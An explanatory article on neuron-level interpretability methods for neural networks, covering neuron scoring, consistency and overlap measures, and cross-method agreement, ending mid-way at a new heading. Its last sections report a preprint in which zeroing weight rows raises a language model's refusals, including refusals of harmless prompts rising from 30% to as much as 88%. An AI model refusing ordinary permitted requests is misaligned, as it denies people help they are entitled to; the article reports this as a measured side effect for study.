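# Testing whether neuron-level explanations of neural networks are stable: consistency checks and small control datasets

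## What does a neuron-level method measure, and why can its results vary?

A neural network computes its output through successive layers of numbers called activations. Neuron-level interpretation is the attempt to identify what individual activations do, such as which ones carry the grammatical number of a noun or lead a language model to refuse a harmful request. It is part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers hope to use it to explain a model's decisions, control them, or remove parts the model doesn't need. Each finding depends on a finite set of examples and one of many scoring methods, so a different sample, prompt wording or method may point to different neurons. Sometimes this is a sign that the original finding was wrong, but results can also differ without anyone having made a mistake, as an example with two neurons will show.

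### Neurons, and two directions of search

In this literature, a neuron is one coordinate of a network's internal activations, but studies differ in which coordinates they count. Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of blocks in which an attention part moves information between word positions and a feed-forward part (the MLP, for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. The MLP expands the vector at a position into a longer hidden vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and projects the result back down. Recent work usually treats the entries of that hidden vector as the neurons. Older work on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, often used the 768 coordinates of a whole layer's output instead.

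This choice affects how many units are needed to explain a behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of units that together account for a behaviour, in the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1. For subject-verb agreement, they needed about a hundredth as many units with the hidden entries as with the MLP's outputs. They conjecture that the nonlinearity encourages features to line up with single hidden entries because it acts on each entry separately. Nothing similar encourages features to line up with single output coordinates.

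One type of method starts from a concept or behaviour and looks for its neurons. It orders neurons by some score to produce a neuron ranking, then selects the top k. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, point out that 768 neurons can be ordered in 768! ways, and that finding even the best subset of a given size is NP-hard, which means no known procedure does it efficiently in general. Every practical ranking is therefore an approximation, and different approximations can produce different rankings even without noise.

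The other direction starts from a neuron and looks for a description. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, write most of the existing methods, theirs being mainly for image models, as a single search:

$$\hat c=\arg\max_{c\in C}\ \widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f,c;D)$$

Here f(x) is the neuron's activation on input x, c(x) is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the concept is to be present in x, D is the set of examples, and sim is a measure of how well f and c match, such as accuracy. The search returns the best-matching concept in the list C, even if the right concept is missing from the list.

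Searching for the neuron that best matches a concept can give a different answer from searching for the concept that best matches a neuron. Suppose neuron 7 scores 0.4 on "country name", more than any other neuron does, but its own highest score is 0.6, on "capitalised word". A search that starts from "country name" ranks neuron 7 first, while a search that starts from neuron 7 returns "capitalised word".

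### Scores that use only the activations

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, compared six ways to rank neurons that need only activations and labels. Let z(n, w) be the activation of neuron n on word w, C the set of words that have the concept, and Ĉ the set of all other words.

The simplest score is the difference between a neuron's mean activation on words with the concept and its mean on words without it:

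$$R(n)=\mu_n(C)-\mu_n(\hat C)$$

Antverg and Belinkov introduced it as Probeless, since it needs no trained classifier. For an attribute with several values, such as grammatical case, they add up the absolute differences over all pairs of values. Fan and colleagues write the score for one concept without the absolute value. If their formula is read literally, a neuron that turns off whenever the concept is present ranks at the bottom of the list instead of the top. The score also depends on scale. A neuron that averages 10 with the concept and 8 without it, but varies widely, outranks one that is always 0.5 with the concept and 0 without it.

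Intersection over union (IoU) counts the words on which the neuron is active and the concept is present, and divides by the words on which at least one of these holds:

$$R(n)=\frac{|\{w: z(n,w)>\delta\}\cap C|}{|\{w: z(n,w)>\delta\}\cup C|}$$

Suppose a neuron's activation exceeds the threshold δ on 50 words, 50 words are country names, and 30 words are in both groups. The neuron's score is then 30/70, or 0.43. The threshold is usually a percentile of the neuron's own activations, so the scale of the activations doesn't affect the score, but the choice of percentile does.

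A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict the concept from all the activations together. For a linear probe with one weight θ per neuron, three common variants differ only in the penalty that training adds to the prediction error:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\sum_w \log P_\theta(c_w\mid z(w))+\lambda_1\sum_n|\theta_n|+\lambda_2\sum_n\theta_n^2$$

The label of word w is c_w, and the score of neuron n is the absolute value of its weight, |θ_n|. The λ₁ term alone (L1, or lasso) drives most weights to exactly zero and leaves a few large ones. The λ₂ term alone (L2, or ridge) shrinks weights without eliminating them and spreads weight across neurons whose activations rise and fall together. The elastic net uses both terms to balance these effects.

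Methods can also differ in how they turn weights into a ranking. When the concept has several labels, an earlier algorithm selected the same number of neurons for each label. Antverg and Belinkov give an example in which one label has ten important neurons and another has two. The top ten then contains five neurons for each label, so three unimportant neurons rank above five important ones. Antverg and Belinkov instead ranked neurons by their average absolute weight across the labels.

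The greedy Gaussian probe, which Torroba Hennigen and colleagues proposed in 2020, models the activations as a multivariate Gaussian distribution and adds neurons one at a time, each time taking the neuron that most improves the prediction given those already chosen:

$$F_{t+1}=F_t\cup\Big\{\arg\max_n \sum_w\log P\big(c_w\mid z_{F_t\cup\{n\}}(w)\big)\Big\}$$

Any subset of a Gaussian's coordinates is also Gaussian, so a single fit works for every subset. But a neuron whose activations don't follow a bell curve may score badly even if it is very informative, and greedy selection can miss a pair of neurons that are useful only together.

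All these scores measure what information a neuron encodes. They do not involve the model's output, so a high score does not show whether the model uses that information.

### Scores that use the output

Connecting a neuron to a behaviour requires a number m that summarises the behaviour. Arora and colleagues use the difference between two logits, the raw scores a language model gives to possible next words before converting them into probabilities. For example, after "The parents", m is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

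Ablation measures how much m falls when one replaces the neuron's activation with a constant, either zero or the neuron's average:

$$m(x)-m\big(x;\ v\leftarrow 0\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad m(x)-m\big(x;\ v\leftarrow \bar v\big)$$

Zero is simpler, but it may be a value that the neuron never takes in normal operation. Patching measures how much m changes when the neuron takes the value it has on another input x′, here "The parent":

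$$m(x)-m\big(x;\ v\leftarrow v(x')\big)$$

Both methods actually intervene on the model, and they take a lot of compute. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studies five small language models with between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons each, and exact patching requires a separate run of the model for every neuron on every prompt. Attribution scores reduce the compute needed by estimating the effects of all neurons at once from one or a few backward passes.

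Activation times gradient estimates the loss from setting the neuron to zero, on the assumption that m responds to the neuron along a straight line:

$$v(x)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

The assumption often fails. Take a metric that rises with the neuron's activation up to 1 and then stays flat, and a neuron whose activation is 3. The gradient at 3 is zero and so is the score, though ablation would cost a full point. Integrated gradients repairs this by averaging the gradient over n steps on the way from a baseline value to the actual one:

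$$\big(v(x)-v(x')\big)\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{v(x')+\frac in(v(x)-v(x'))}$$

The average slope on the path from 0 to 3 is one third, and multiplying it by three recovers the missing point. With the ten steps that Arora and colleagues used, the result is 0.9, because only three of the ten evaluation points lie on the sloped part. The number of steps is thus another setting that can change a neuron's rank.

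Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the metric as a total and distributes it backward, layer by layer, among the units that contributed to it. A neuron's relevance is its activation times a propagation coefficient ρ, and the rules that determine ρ aim to keep the total the same from one layer to the next. For a purely linear layer the plainest of these rules gives the same result as activation times gradient. The methods come apart at the nonlinear steps. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, combine LRP with patching. Their score is the change in activation between two inputs times the LRP coefficient in place of the ordinary gradient:

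$$\mathrm{RelP}(v)=\big(v(x)-v(x')\big)\,\rho_v$$

In practice, RelP computes ρ by holding constant the attention weights, the denominator of the normalisation step, and the gating factor of the activation function during the backward pass. For example, the activation function SiLU multiplies its input u by a gating factor σ(u) between 0 and 1. The ordinary gradient includes a term for how σ changes with u, which RelP omits. Where the network multiplies two signals, each gets half the relevance.

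Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the shortcuts with real patching on 100 pairs of sentences in which a model must name the recipient of a gift. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, a 2019 language model, ordinary gradients correlated with patching at 0.006 and RelP at 0.956. The comparison summed the scores over all hidden dimensions of the MLP outputs, so it does not show that RelP scores single neurons accurately. Arora and colleagues give evidence closer to the neuron level. With RelP, about 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of Llama's agreement behaviour, while integrated gradients needed more. This result supports the set of neurons as a whole but does not verify how they are ranked within it.

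Scores depend on two conventions, the sign and the baseline. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues subtract the original activation from the patched one, while Arora and colleagues do the reverse, as in the formula above, so a ranking by signed score flips between the two papers unless one corrects for it. With "The parent" as the baseline, a neuron that responds to any noun scores near zero because it responds equally to both inputs, but with a baseline of zero, as in the version for data without matched pairs, the same neuron can score high. Both scores have the same name, but the first measures what distinguishes plural from singular in this example, and the second measures what contributes to the verb at all.

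### Two identical neurons

Let neurons A and B be exact copies. Both are at 1 when the concept is present and at 0 when it is absent, and the network reads only the larger of the two, max(A, B). Everything about this network is known, and there is no noise. The methods give these scores:

| Method | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1 | 1 |
| Intersection over union, threshold 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
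| L1 probe with total weight 2 | anything from 0 to 2 | 2 minus the weight of A |
| L2 or elastic-net probe with total weight 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from zero, one neuron at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Zero ablation, one neuron at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Patching a value of 1 into an input without the concept | 1 | 1 |

The probe's prediction depends only on the sum of the two weights. The L1 penalty is 2λ₁ for the splits (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), and for every other non-negative split with the same sum, so the result depends on where the optimisation starts or the order in which it updates the weights. The L2 penalty is 4λ₂ for (2, 0) and 2λ₂ for (1, 1), so it favours the even split. The elastic net also favours the even split, because its L1 part is the same for all these splits and only its L2 part differs. The greedy Gaussian probe selects one of the two neurons, after which the copy adds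 no information and ranks lower.

If one L1 run selects neuron A and the next selects its copy B, the two selections have nothing in common, even though both neurons carry the concept perfectly. A tiny difference between the copies can make the selection consistent, but the choice is still arbitrary. If B is 1.01 times A, the probe will pick B every time, because the L1 penalty is lowest with all the weight on B. B needs a slightly smaller weight than A for the same effect. Rescaling the activations so that each neuron has the same spread, a routine step before training a probe, removes this difference, and the penalty no longer favors either neuron.

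Different interventions on A and B also give different results. When the concept is present, setting either neuron to zero leaves the output at max(0, 1) = 1, but setting both to zero removes the signal. Someone who screens neurons one at a time would therefore discard both. Integrated gradients fails in the same way, because the output stays flat while one neuron changes and its copy remains at 1. (The plain gradient is undefined where A equals B, so the software's convention determines whether each neuron gets half the credit or one gets all of it.) Mean ablation gives a different result. If half of the inputs have the concept, A's average is 0.5. Fixing A at that value leaves the output at 1 with the concept but raises it from 0 to 0.5 without it, which halves the gap that carries the signal. Patching A's value of 1 into an input without the concept gives max(1, 0) = 1, so A alone is enough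 to switch the signal on.

So A is sufficient but, by the test of zero ablation, unnecessary. It helps to measure the two properties separately, as *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) does. It defines necessity as the share of the correct verb's advantage that mean ablation removes, and sufficiency as the share of the switch between singular and plural that patching reproduces.

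If the network read A + B instead of max(A, B), ablating A or B alone would remove half the signal, but every score computed only from activations would stay the same. Even a very large study of the activations therefore could not reveal the difference.

Exact copies of neurons are rare in trained networks, but looser redundancy seems common. Fan and colleagues found neurons in the last layer the hardest to interpret and attributed this to strong correlations among them. In most configurations, Antverg and Belinkov could set about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2 of a multilingual BERT to zero without affecting the predicted words. The ranking they used to order the neurons made little difference, even when it put the supposedly most important ones first. The remaining coordinates and the surrounding words evidently gave the model enough information to predict the same words.

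The toy case casts doubt only on localisation claims. "The behaviour resides in A" is false in it, although "A carries the concept" is true and "A influences the output" is true in at least one sense. An unstable selection counts heavily against the localisation claim but not against the two weaker claims.

### What a consistency test changes

Consistency is agreement of results when something that should not matter changes. A report of consistency means little until one knows what changed.

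One check changes only the *run or seed* and keeps the model, the data and the settings fixed. *NeST* (2026), a preprint about adjusting only the neurons that matter for a language model's safety, does this for its probes, with the same prompts and the same selection threshold each time. The check is uninformative for methods without randomness. Difference of means, for example, always computes the same ranking from the same data, so its perfect score is not evidence in its favour. Some researchers also use agreement across seeds as a filter. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of language models trained on protein sequences, runs its search with five seeds and keeps only the components that at least four of the searches select.

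A ranking can change when it is computed on a new sample of examples from the same source. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) call this resampling variance in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that we should expect it. They say that a component's causal effect varies a good deal from one input to the next, so any score averaged over a dataset is an estimate with some error, and fast approximations add more error.

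For the search from neuron to description, Yan and colleagues put a bound on the sampling error. If the measure of match is accuracy and the examples are independent draws, then with probability at least 1 − δ every one of the |C| candidate concepts has a measured score within

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2|D|}}$$

of its true score. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, r is 0.023. The bound therefore cannot exclude that two descriptions whose true scores lie within 0.046 of each other change places in the next sample. This is a worst-case guarantee and typical errors are smaller, but related concepts such as "dog" and "animal fur" can easily lie that close. To measure the instability directly, the same paper draws many new datasets from the original one, with replacement (the bootstrap), repeats the search on each, and counts how often every description wins.

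The neurons a method identifies can change when the prompt is reworded, even if the task stays the same. Wu and colleagues call this rephrasing variance and attribute it to the model itself, which, on their evidence, uses different circuits for different templates. If they are right, the change reflects how the model works, and averaging it out as measurement noise would hide this.

Results can vary with the dataset, since two collections of examples for the same concept may differ in topic, source, length and much else. *NeST* replaces its set of harmful prompts with another and keeps the benign prompts the same. The concern is a circuit "overfitting to dataset-specific spurious cues" (*Certified Circuits*, 2026). A new dataset is also a new sample with new wordings, so low agreement between two datasets is hard to interpret unless it is compared with the agreement between two halves of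 a single dataset.

Results can vary with the method used to score neurons, even when the model and the examples stay fixed. Li and Subramani found a neuron overlap of only 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1, between integrated gradients and RelP.

*The trained model.* Yao and colleagues examined ten versions of the open model pythia-410m trained with different seeds, along with snapshots from different points of training. Neuron 512 in one network has no special relation to neuron 512 in a network trained from a different starting point, because permuting an MLP's hidden units along with their weights leaves its function unchanged. Researchers can still meaningfully compare how many neurons a behaviour needs across seeds, or what those neurons do. Yao and colleagues compare the number across seeds, and they compare neuron identities only between snapshots of a single training run.

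There is also agreement between individual inputs. Most methods average their scores over a dataset, and an average can look orderly when no single example resembles it. Li and Subramani therefore select neurons for each prompt separately. If C_i is the selection for prompt i, and S_P is the set of neurons that occur in at least a fraction P of these selections, they report

$$\mathrm{Reuse}@P=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|S_P\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

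which is the average share of a prompt's own neurons that also belong to the common stock. If each prompt selects 100 neurons and on average 15 of them recur in half or more of the prompts, Reuse@50% is 0.15. Wu and colleagues study something that sounds similar, under the name sample-wise variance, but there the circuit stays the same and its measured quality fluctuates from one input to another. They regard most of that fluctuation as harmless, a product of how the quality score is defined.

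### Shared neurons and chance

The usual measure of agreement between two selections S and T is the Jaccard overlap, the number of neurons they share divided by the number found in either:

$$J(S,T)=\frac{|S\cap T|}{|S\cup T|}$$

Jaccard overlap is intersection over union, like the earlier score, but it compares sets of neurons instead of sets of words. It runs from 0 for disjoint sets to 1 for identical ones, and it tends to be lower than people expect. Antverg and Belinkov ranked neurons for grammatical number in Spanish and in French, in layer 7 of their multilingual BERT, and the two top-100 lists shared 70 neurons. The union has 100 + 100 − 70 = 130 members, so the Jaccard overlap is 70/130, or 0.54. It would have been 0.33 with 50 shared neurons and 0.82 with 90.

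Some overlap arises by chance. Two sets of k neurons drawn at random from N share k²/N neurons on average, since each neuron in one set has a k/N chance of being in the other. Three sets share k³/N² on average. With k = 100 and N = 768, that is about 13 neurons for two sets and about 1.7 for three, in line with the values that Antverg and Belinkov compute. For two sets, 13 shared neurons correspond to a Jaccard overlap of 0.07. The standard deviation of the chance overlap between two sets is a little over 3 neurons, so 70 shared neurons are far more than random drawing would produce.

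In models with hundreds of thousands of neurons, random selections barely overlap. Two random sets of 1,000 from 229,376 share four or five neurons on average. A larger overlap can still mean little, because real methods do not draw equally from all neurons. Suppose that two scores are both higher for neurons with large activations, and that in a layer of 768 this effectively restricts them to the same 200. Two random selections of 100 from those 200 share 50 on average, a Jaccard overlap of about 0.33, even if neither is related to the concept. A better baseline is the overlap between the same methods' selections for an unrelated concept or for shuffled labels.

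Jaccard overlap also has limitations. It ignores order, so the neurons ranked first and hundredth count the same. It penalises differences in size, so a selection of 40 neurons that lies entirely within a selection of 100 scores 0.4. It also doesn't account for interchangeable neurons. If one run picks neuron A and another picks its copy B, the overlap is zero, the same as if one run had picked the right neuron and the other an irrelevant one.

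### Consistency and faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes. Consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. The L1 probe that alternates between A and B is inconsistent, yet each of its answers is true but incomplete. An explanation can also be consistent and unfaithful. Yan and colleagues imagine a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, with a neuron that seems to detect lung opacity but actually responds to hospital-specific markings. If the markings and the opacity always occur together in the available scans, every seed and every new sample will produce the label "lung opacity", and very likely every method will too. Repeating the test reduces random error, but not error caused by how the examples were collected.

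The word "faithfulness" needs watching, because papers use it for narrower things. Arora and colleagues mean by it the share of a behaviour that survives when one mean-ablates everything outside the circuit:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[m(\text{circuit})-m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}\,[m(\text{model})-m(\varnothing)]}$$

where ∅ stands for the model with all units in question ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit preserves the metric on those inputs. It is compatible with a wrong story about what the units inside the circuit represent. In Yan and colleagues' theory, an explanation is faithful if the concept matches the neuron closely over the whole population from which the examples come, and not merely over the sample. Their bound guarantees as much, given enough examples. But in a population where markings and opacity always go together, "lung opacity" matches the neuron perfectly, and the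 guarantee holds for a description that is false of the mechanism.

A scan with opacity and no markings, and one with markings and healthy lungs, would help distinguish the two descriptions, because they make opposite predictions about each scan. A collection of such cases is called a control dataset. More scans from the same hospitals will not help with this.

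## Do different methods pick the same neurons?

Applying a second method to the same examples is quicker than collecting new ones. If a probe and a difference of means both rank neuron 7 first, its rank is less likely to be a quirk of one formula. Fan and colleagues based an evaluation on the hypothesis that neurons found by several methods carry more information than neurons found by only one. They wanted an alternative to judging a selection by the accuracy of a new probe, because that test favours methods that use probes. They describe their study as the first thorough comparison of such methods for language models.

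The study covers the six activation-based methods from the previous section: Probeless (the difference of means), IoU, the greedy Gaussian probe, and linear probes with lasso, ridge and elastic-net penalties. The models are BERT and two successors, RoBERTa and the multilingual XLM-R. All three have 12 layers of 768 neurons. The concepts are 20 part-of-speech tags, three semantic tags such as present tense, and ten tags for syntactic chunks such as noun phrases. For every tag, each method selected its top 10, 30 and 50 neurons from one layer at a time.

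### Voting on neurons

Let S_m be the top s neurons according to method m, and M the number of methods. AvgOverlap is the mean Jaccard overlap between one method's selection and the selections of all the others:

$$\mathrm{AvgOverlap}(m)=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j\neq m}J(S_m,S_j)$$

NeuronVote adapts the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate more points the higher a voter ranks it. Every method except the one under test gives s points to its top-ranked neuron, s − 1 to its second, and so on, and none to neurons outside its top s. The s neurons with the most points form the consensus. The score is the Jaccard overlap between this consensus and the selection of the method under test.

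Suppose s is 3 and three voters rank the neurons (5, 9, 2), (9, 5, 7) and (9, 4, 5). Neuron 9 gets 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 points, neuron 5 gets 6, neuron 4 gets 2, and neurons 2 and 7 get 1 each, so the consensus is {9, 5, 4}. A method that selects these three neurons has a NeuronVote of 1 but an AvgOverlap of only 0.67, because its overlaps with the three voters are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. NeuronVote tends to be higher because the consensus leaves out most neurons that only one voter picked. NeuronVote depends on the order of the voters' lists but not on the order of the list being tested.

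For parts of speech in BERT, averaged over the three list lengths and over layers 1, 6 and 12, the scores were:

| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic-net probe | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso probe | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Ridge probe | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Gaussian probe | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random selection | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Random selection scores as expected by chance, which for two lists of these lengths is a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.020. Every method scores higher, so they all respond to something in common. The Gaussian probe has the lowest AvgOverlap, but it is still four times the random score.

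Fan and colleagues call Probeless the most consistent method. In RoBERTa and XLM-R, it has the highest NeuronVote for parts of speech in every layer. In BERT, the elastic net scores higher than Probeless in nine of the thirteen layers (counting the input embeddings as a layer), mostly by small margins. Probeless still has the higher average in the table, largely because of the last layer.

### How much do the lists share?

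Only the closest pairs of methods share over 60% of their rankings, although the study's abstract reports that figure for the methods in general. In BERT, Probeless and the elastic net overlapped by up to 66%, and the elastic net and the lasso by up to 64%. Probeless and the lasso reached 55% in layer 1. Ridge never overlapped with another method by more than 29%. IoU and Probeless overlapped by at most 30%, although both work directly from activations without training a classifier. The Gaussian probe's rankings overlapped little with those of any other method.

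These percentages are also ambiguous, because the paper defines them as an intersection without giving the denominator. If 66% is the share of each list that also appears in the other, the Jaccard overlap is 0.49. If 66% is already the Jaccard overlap, two lists of 50 neurons share about 40. The random baseline of under 3% fits the Jaccard reading better, since chance gives a Jaccard overlap of 2.0% and a shared fraction of 3.9%.

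Agreement falls in the last layer for some methods but not for others. Between layers 6 and 12 of BERT, NeuronVote dropped from 0.544 to 0.391 for the elastic net and from 0.545 to 0.395 for the lasso, but only from 0.550 to 0.515 for Probeless. For ridge, it rose slightly in RoBERTa and XLM-R. Fan and colleagues suspect that last-layer neurons are correlated, which would explain this pattern, since the lasso chose arbitrarily between the two identical neurons while Probeless and ridge treated them alike. If this explanation is right, the drop comes from how the methods handle redundancy, and the neurons the lasso selects in layer 12 may be as informative as the ones it leaves out.

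### When is agreement evidence?

The case for trusting neurons that several methods select depends on the methods making different mistakes. Suppose that 30 of 768 neurons carry a concept, and that two methods each select 30 neurons, half of them right. If the methods err independently, they will share about 7.5 right neurons and 0.3 wrong ones, so about 96% of the shared neurons are right, compared with half of each list. But if both methods select the same 15 wrong neurons, perhaps because these have large activations, the shared set contains 7.5 right neurons and 15 wrong ones. Only a third of the shared neurons are then right, which is worse than either list alone.

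Fan and colleagues themselves warn that a group of methods with nearly identical rankings could form a "lobby" and lower the score of a method that differs from them. A method that discovers an entirely new set of neurons would also score badly, even if it were correct. They expect a large and diverse panel to prevent this, and consider the second scenario more theoretical than practical.

Their own panel is not very diverse, however, since three of the six methods are linear probes that differ only in the penalty. An appendix to the study compares Probeless with the elastic net under all 15 combinations of the other four methods as voters. Probeless wins every combination without the lasso. When the lasso is the only voter, the elastic net wins by 0.516 to 0.449, and it also wins narrowly when the lasso is paired with either the Gaussian probe or ridge. This shows that a method can gain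 votes by resembling a voter. But Probeless wins the other five combinations that include the lasso, so its lead doesn't depend on excluding methods similar to the elastic net.

The same problem arises when the scores are used to judge new methods, as Fan and colleagues propose. They demonstrate this use with MeanSelect, a new method that divides the difference of means by the range of the neuron's activations on words with the concept. MeanSelect scores between 0.40 and 0.48 in the three BERT layers, which they take as a reason to trust it. But MeanSelect is a rescaled version of Probeless, the method it overlaps with most, so part of its score comes from agreement with a method that has almost the same formula.

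In one study of language neurons, the method whose results differed from the others found neurons they had missed. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), a preprint, compares three ways to find neurons specific to one of seven languages in Llama 3.1 8B. Two of them count how often a neuron's activation is positive in each language, and look for neurons that are positive mostly in a few languages. The new method compares the whole distribution of activation values, including negative ones, so it can find a neuron whose values for English are all negative but clearly separate from its values for the other languages.

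To test each selection, the researchers replaced the neurons' activations with their average over the other languages. Doing this to the English neurons chosen by the two older methods did no measurable damage to the model's English. Doing it to those chosen by the new method raised the model's prediction error on English Wikipedia text by 1.47, measured as the average negative log-probability of the next token. A vote among the three methods would have favoured the two older ones, which share most of their formula. For Chinese, however, the new method's single-language neurons had almost no effect, and most of its Chinese neurons were shared with other languages, above all Japanese.

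The same preprint also shows that measures can agree because their formulas are similar. Its method measures how much the activation distributions for two languages overlap. Three other measures that ignore the scale of the activations selected nearly the same neurons, while two that depend on scale selected different ones. The agreement suggests that the choice among scale-free measures matters little, but it is weak evidence that they select the right neurons.

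### A causal test of consensus

A direct test of the voting hypothesis is to remove neurons and see whether agreement between methods predicts the damage. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. It is a recent preprint, and most of its checks on consensus cover only two models.

The researchers treat each row of a weight matrix as a unit, and each row produces one output coordinate of a linear step. Zeroing a row in either of the MLP's expanding projections silences one neuron in the sense used here. The audit also includes rows in the attention part and in the projection back down, so Llama 3.1 8B has about 1.4 million rows. Each method uses 128 passages from Wikipedia to rank all the rows by importance for predicting text. The researchers then zero the 30% that a method ranks lowest and measure perplexity,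 which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would make prediction as hard as it is for the model. If the ranking is good, perplexity should stay low. In a separate run, they zero the 30% that the method ranks highest, which should raise perplexity sharply.

The methods include LRP, integrated gradients and some simpler scores. Mean activation is the average size of a row's output. Magnitude is the average size of its weights, and Wanda multiplies the size of the weights by the size of their inputs. To combine LRP and integrated gradients, the researchers average each row's rank in the two lists. They also test the rows that both methods select and the rows that only one selects. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, whose perplexity before any removal is 10.6, were:

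| How the rows were chosen | Perplexity without the lowest-ranked rows | Perplexity without the highest-ranked rows, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by both LRP and integrated gradients | 10.7 | 1.39 |
| Selected by LRP only | 28.0 | 3.32 |
| Selected by integrated gradients only | 28.3 | 1.88 |
| Average of the two ranks | 66.1 | 1.54 |
| Integrated gradients | 97.8 | 1.40 |
| LRP averaged with shuffled ranks | 119 | 1.96 |
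| Random rows, same number per layer as LRP | 459 | 0.49 |
| LRP | 830 | 8.32 |
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 0.93 |
| Wanda | 360,083 | 0.98 |
| Random rows | 762,286 | 0.65 |

The simple scores favor one another, as Fan and colleagues feared similar methods would. At 30%, mean activation and Wanda selected nearly the same attention rows, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.91, and both destroyed the model by removing rows they had ranked as unimportant. Computing AvgOverlap from the published overlaps for attention rows, with magnitude, Wanda, mean activation, LRP and integrated gradients as the voters, gives Wanda 0.42, mean activation 0.41, magnitude 0.35, integrated gradients 0.20 and LRP 0.15, so the three worst methods rank first. This doesn't refute the ranking from BERT, where all the methods aimed at a specific concept, but it shows that the winner of a vote depends on which methods are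 included.

Mean activation is also very consistent across sample sizes. Its rankings from 8 and from 128 passages had a rank correlation of 0.994, compared with 0.913 for LRP. But removing its lowest-ranked rows did far more damage than removing LRP's.

Eswar and colleagues conclude that rows on which LRP and integrated gradients disagree carry stronger causal signal than those on which they agree. Their evidence is that the rows selected by LRP alone beat those selected by averaging the two methods' ranks in both columns, and did so again in a second model, Qwen3 8B. They had combined the methods because they expected them to fail in different places. If they do, a row that only one method finds may be correct, and averaging the ranks pushes it down the list.

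This conclusion needs qualifying, because the "agreed set" here is the average of the ranks. Strict agreement worked very well for finding rows that a model can do without: the rows that both methods selected were the safest of all to remove, with almost no rise in perplexity. This advantage doesn't seem to come only from removing fewer rows. The two 30% selections have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.5, so they share roughly 20% of all rows, and removing 20% by average rank raised perplexity to 30.

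The comparison that favours disagreement may partly reflect how many rows were removed. By the same estimate, the rows selected by LRP alone are only about 10% of the total, unless the researchers filled the selection up to 30%. Removing 10% by average rank gives a perplexity of 16, better than the 28 for the rows selected by LRP alone. The values in the other column are of little use for comparing degrees of importance. A model that guessed uniformly among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 128,000, so all the values in that column describe a model that no longer works. In Qwen3, removing the rows selected by both methods did far less damage than removing those selected by LRP alone, with perplexities of 0.16 million and 59 million, but both values are again beyond the point of collapse.

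Two controls weaken the case that the average succeeded because the methods agree. Averaging LRP's ranks with a shuffled version of the integrated-gradients ranks cut perplexity from 830 to 119, although a shuffled list carries no information about individual rows. Using the real ranks cut it to 66, so agreement contributed something, but much of the improvement over LRP came from adding noise. Random rows with the same distribution over layers also did less damage than the rows LRP chose. At this cut-off, LRP seems to have identified layers that can spare many rows, but not the right rows within them.

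### Two different selections, the same behaviour

The audit also covers refusal, where low overlap has a different meaning than it does for general language ability. Eswar and colleagues measured refusal as the average logit of words that open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", minus the average logit of words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". They used LRP or integrated gradients on 64 pairs of harmful and similar but benign prompts to estimate how strongly each row pushed this difference towards compliance. They gave the highest ranks to rows that did so more on harmful prompts than on benign ones, and penalized rows important to language in general. Then they zeroed the top rows and counted refusals on new prompts.

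The unedited Llama 3.1 8B refused 49% of the hateful requests. Zeroing the rows picked by LRP raised this to 82%, and zeroing those picked by integrated gradients raised it to 84%. For crime requests, which the unedited model refused less often, the rates rose to 91% and 84%. Refusals of the matched benign prompts stayed at 8% or below. Yet the top 1% of rows from the two methods had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.06 in both domains, and between 0.03 and 0.06 across all five domains and four models. An overlap of 0.06 means that about 11 of every 100 rows in one list are also in the other. That is well above the chance value of 0.005, but a vote that kept only the rows picked by both methods would still discard most of each list.

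The choice of rows mattered here. Random rows with the same distribution over layers gave an average refusal rate of 27% in the hate domain, while LRP's rows gave 81% in the same test. The researchers ran this control only for LRP on Llama 3.1 8B, with three random draws per domain.

They conclude that the part of the network that produces refusal is redundant, and that many different sets of rows are enough to produce it, much as either of the two identical neurons was enough to carry the signal. But the edits work by removing rows that favour compliance, so the result could also mean that there are many ways to weaken compliance. Some of the edits also had unwanted effects. On harmless prompts that sound harmful, the refusal rate rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. For medical and legal requests, the LRP edits had to remove about 10% of all rows, after which the model could no longer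 solve school mathematics problems. The overlap figures are also for a fixed 1% of rows, whereas the edits removed between 0.5% and 15%.

### Agreement depends on the cut-off

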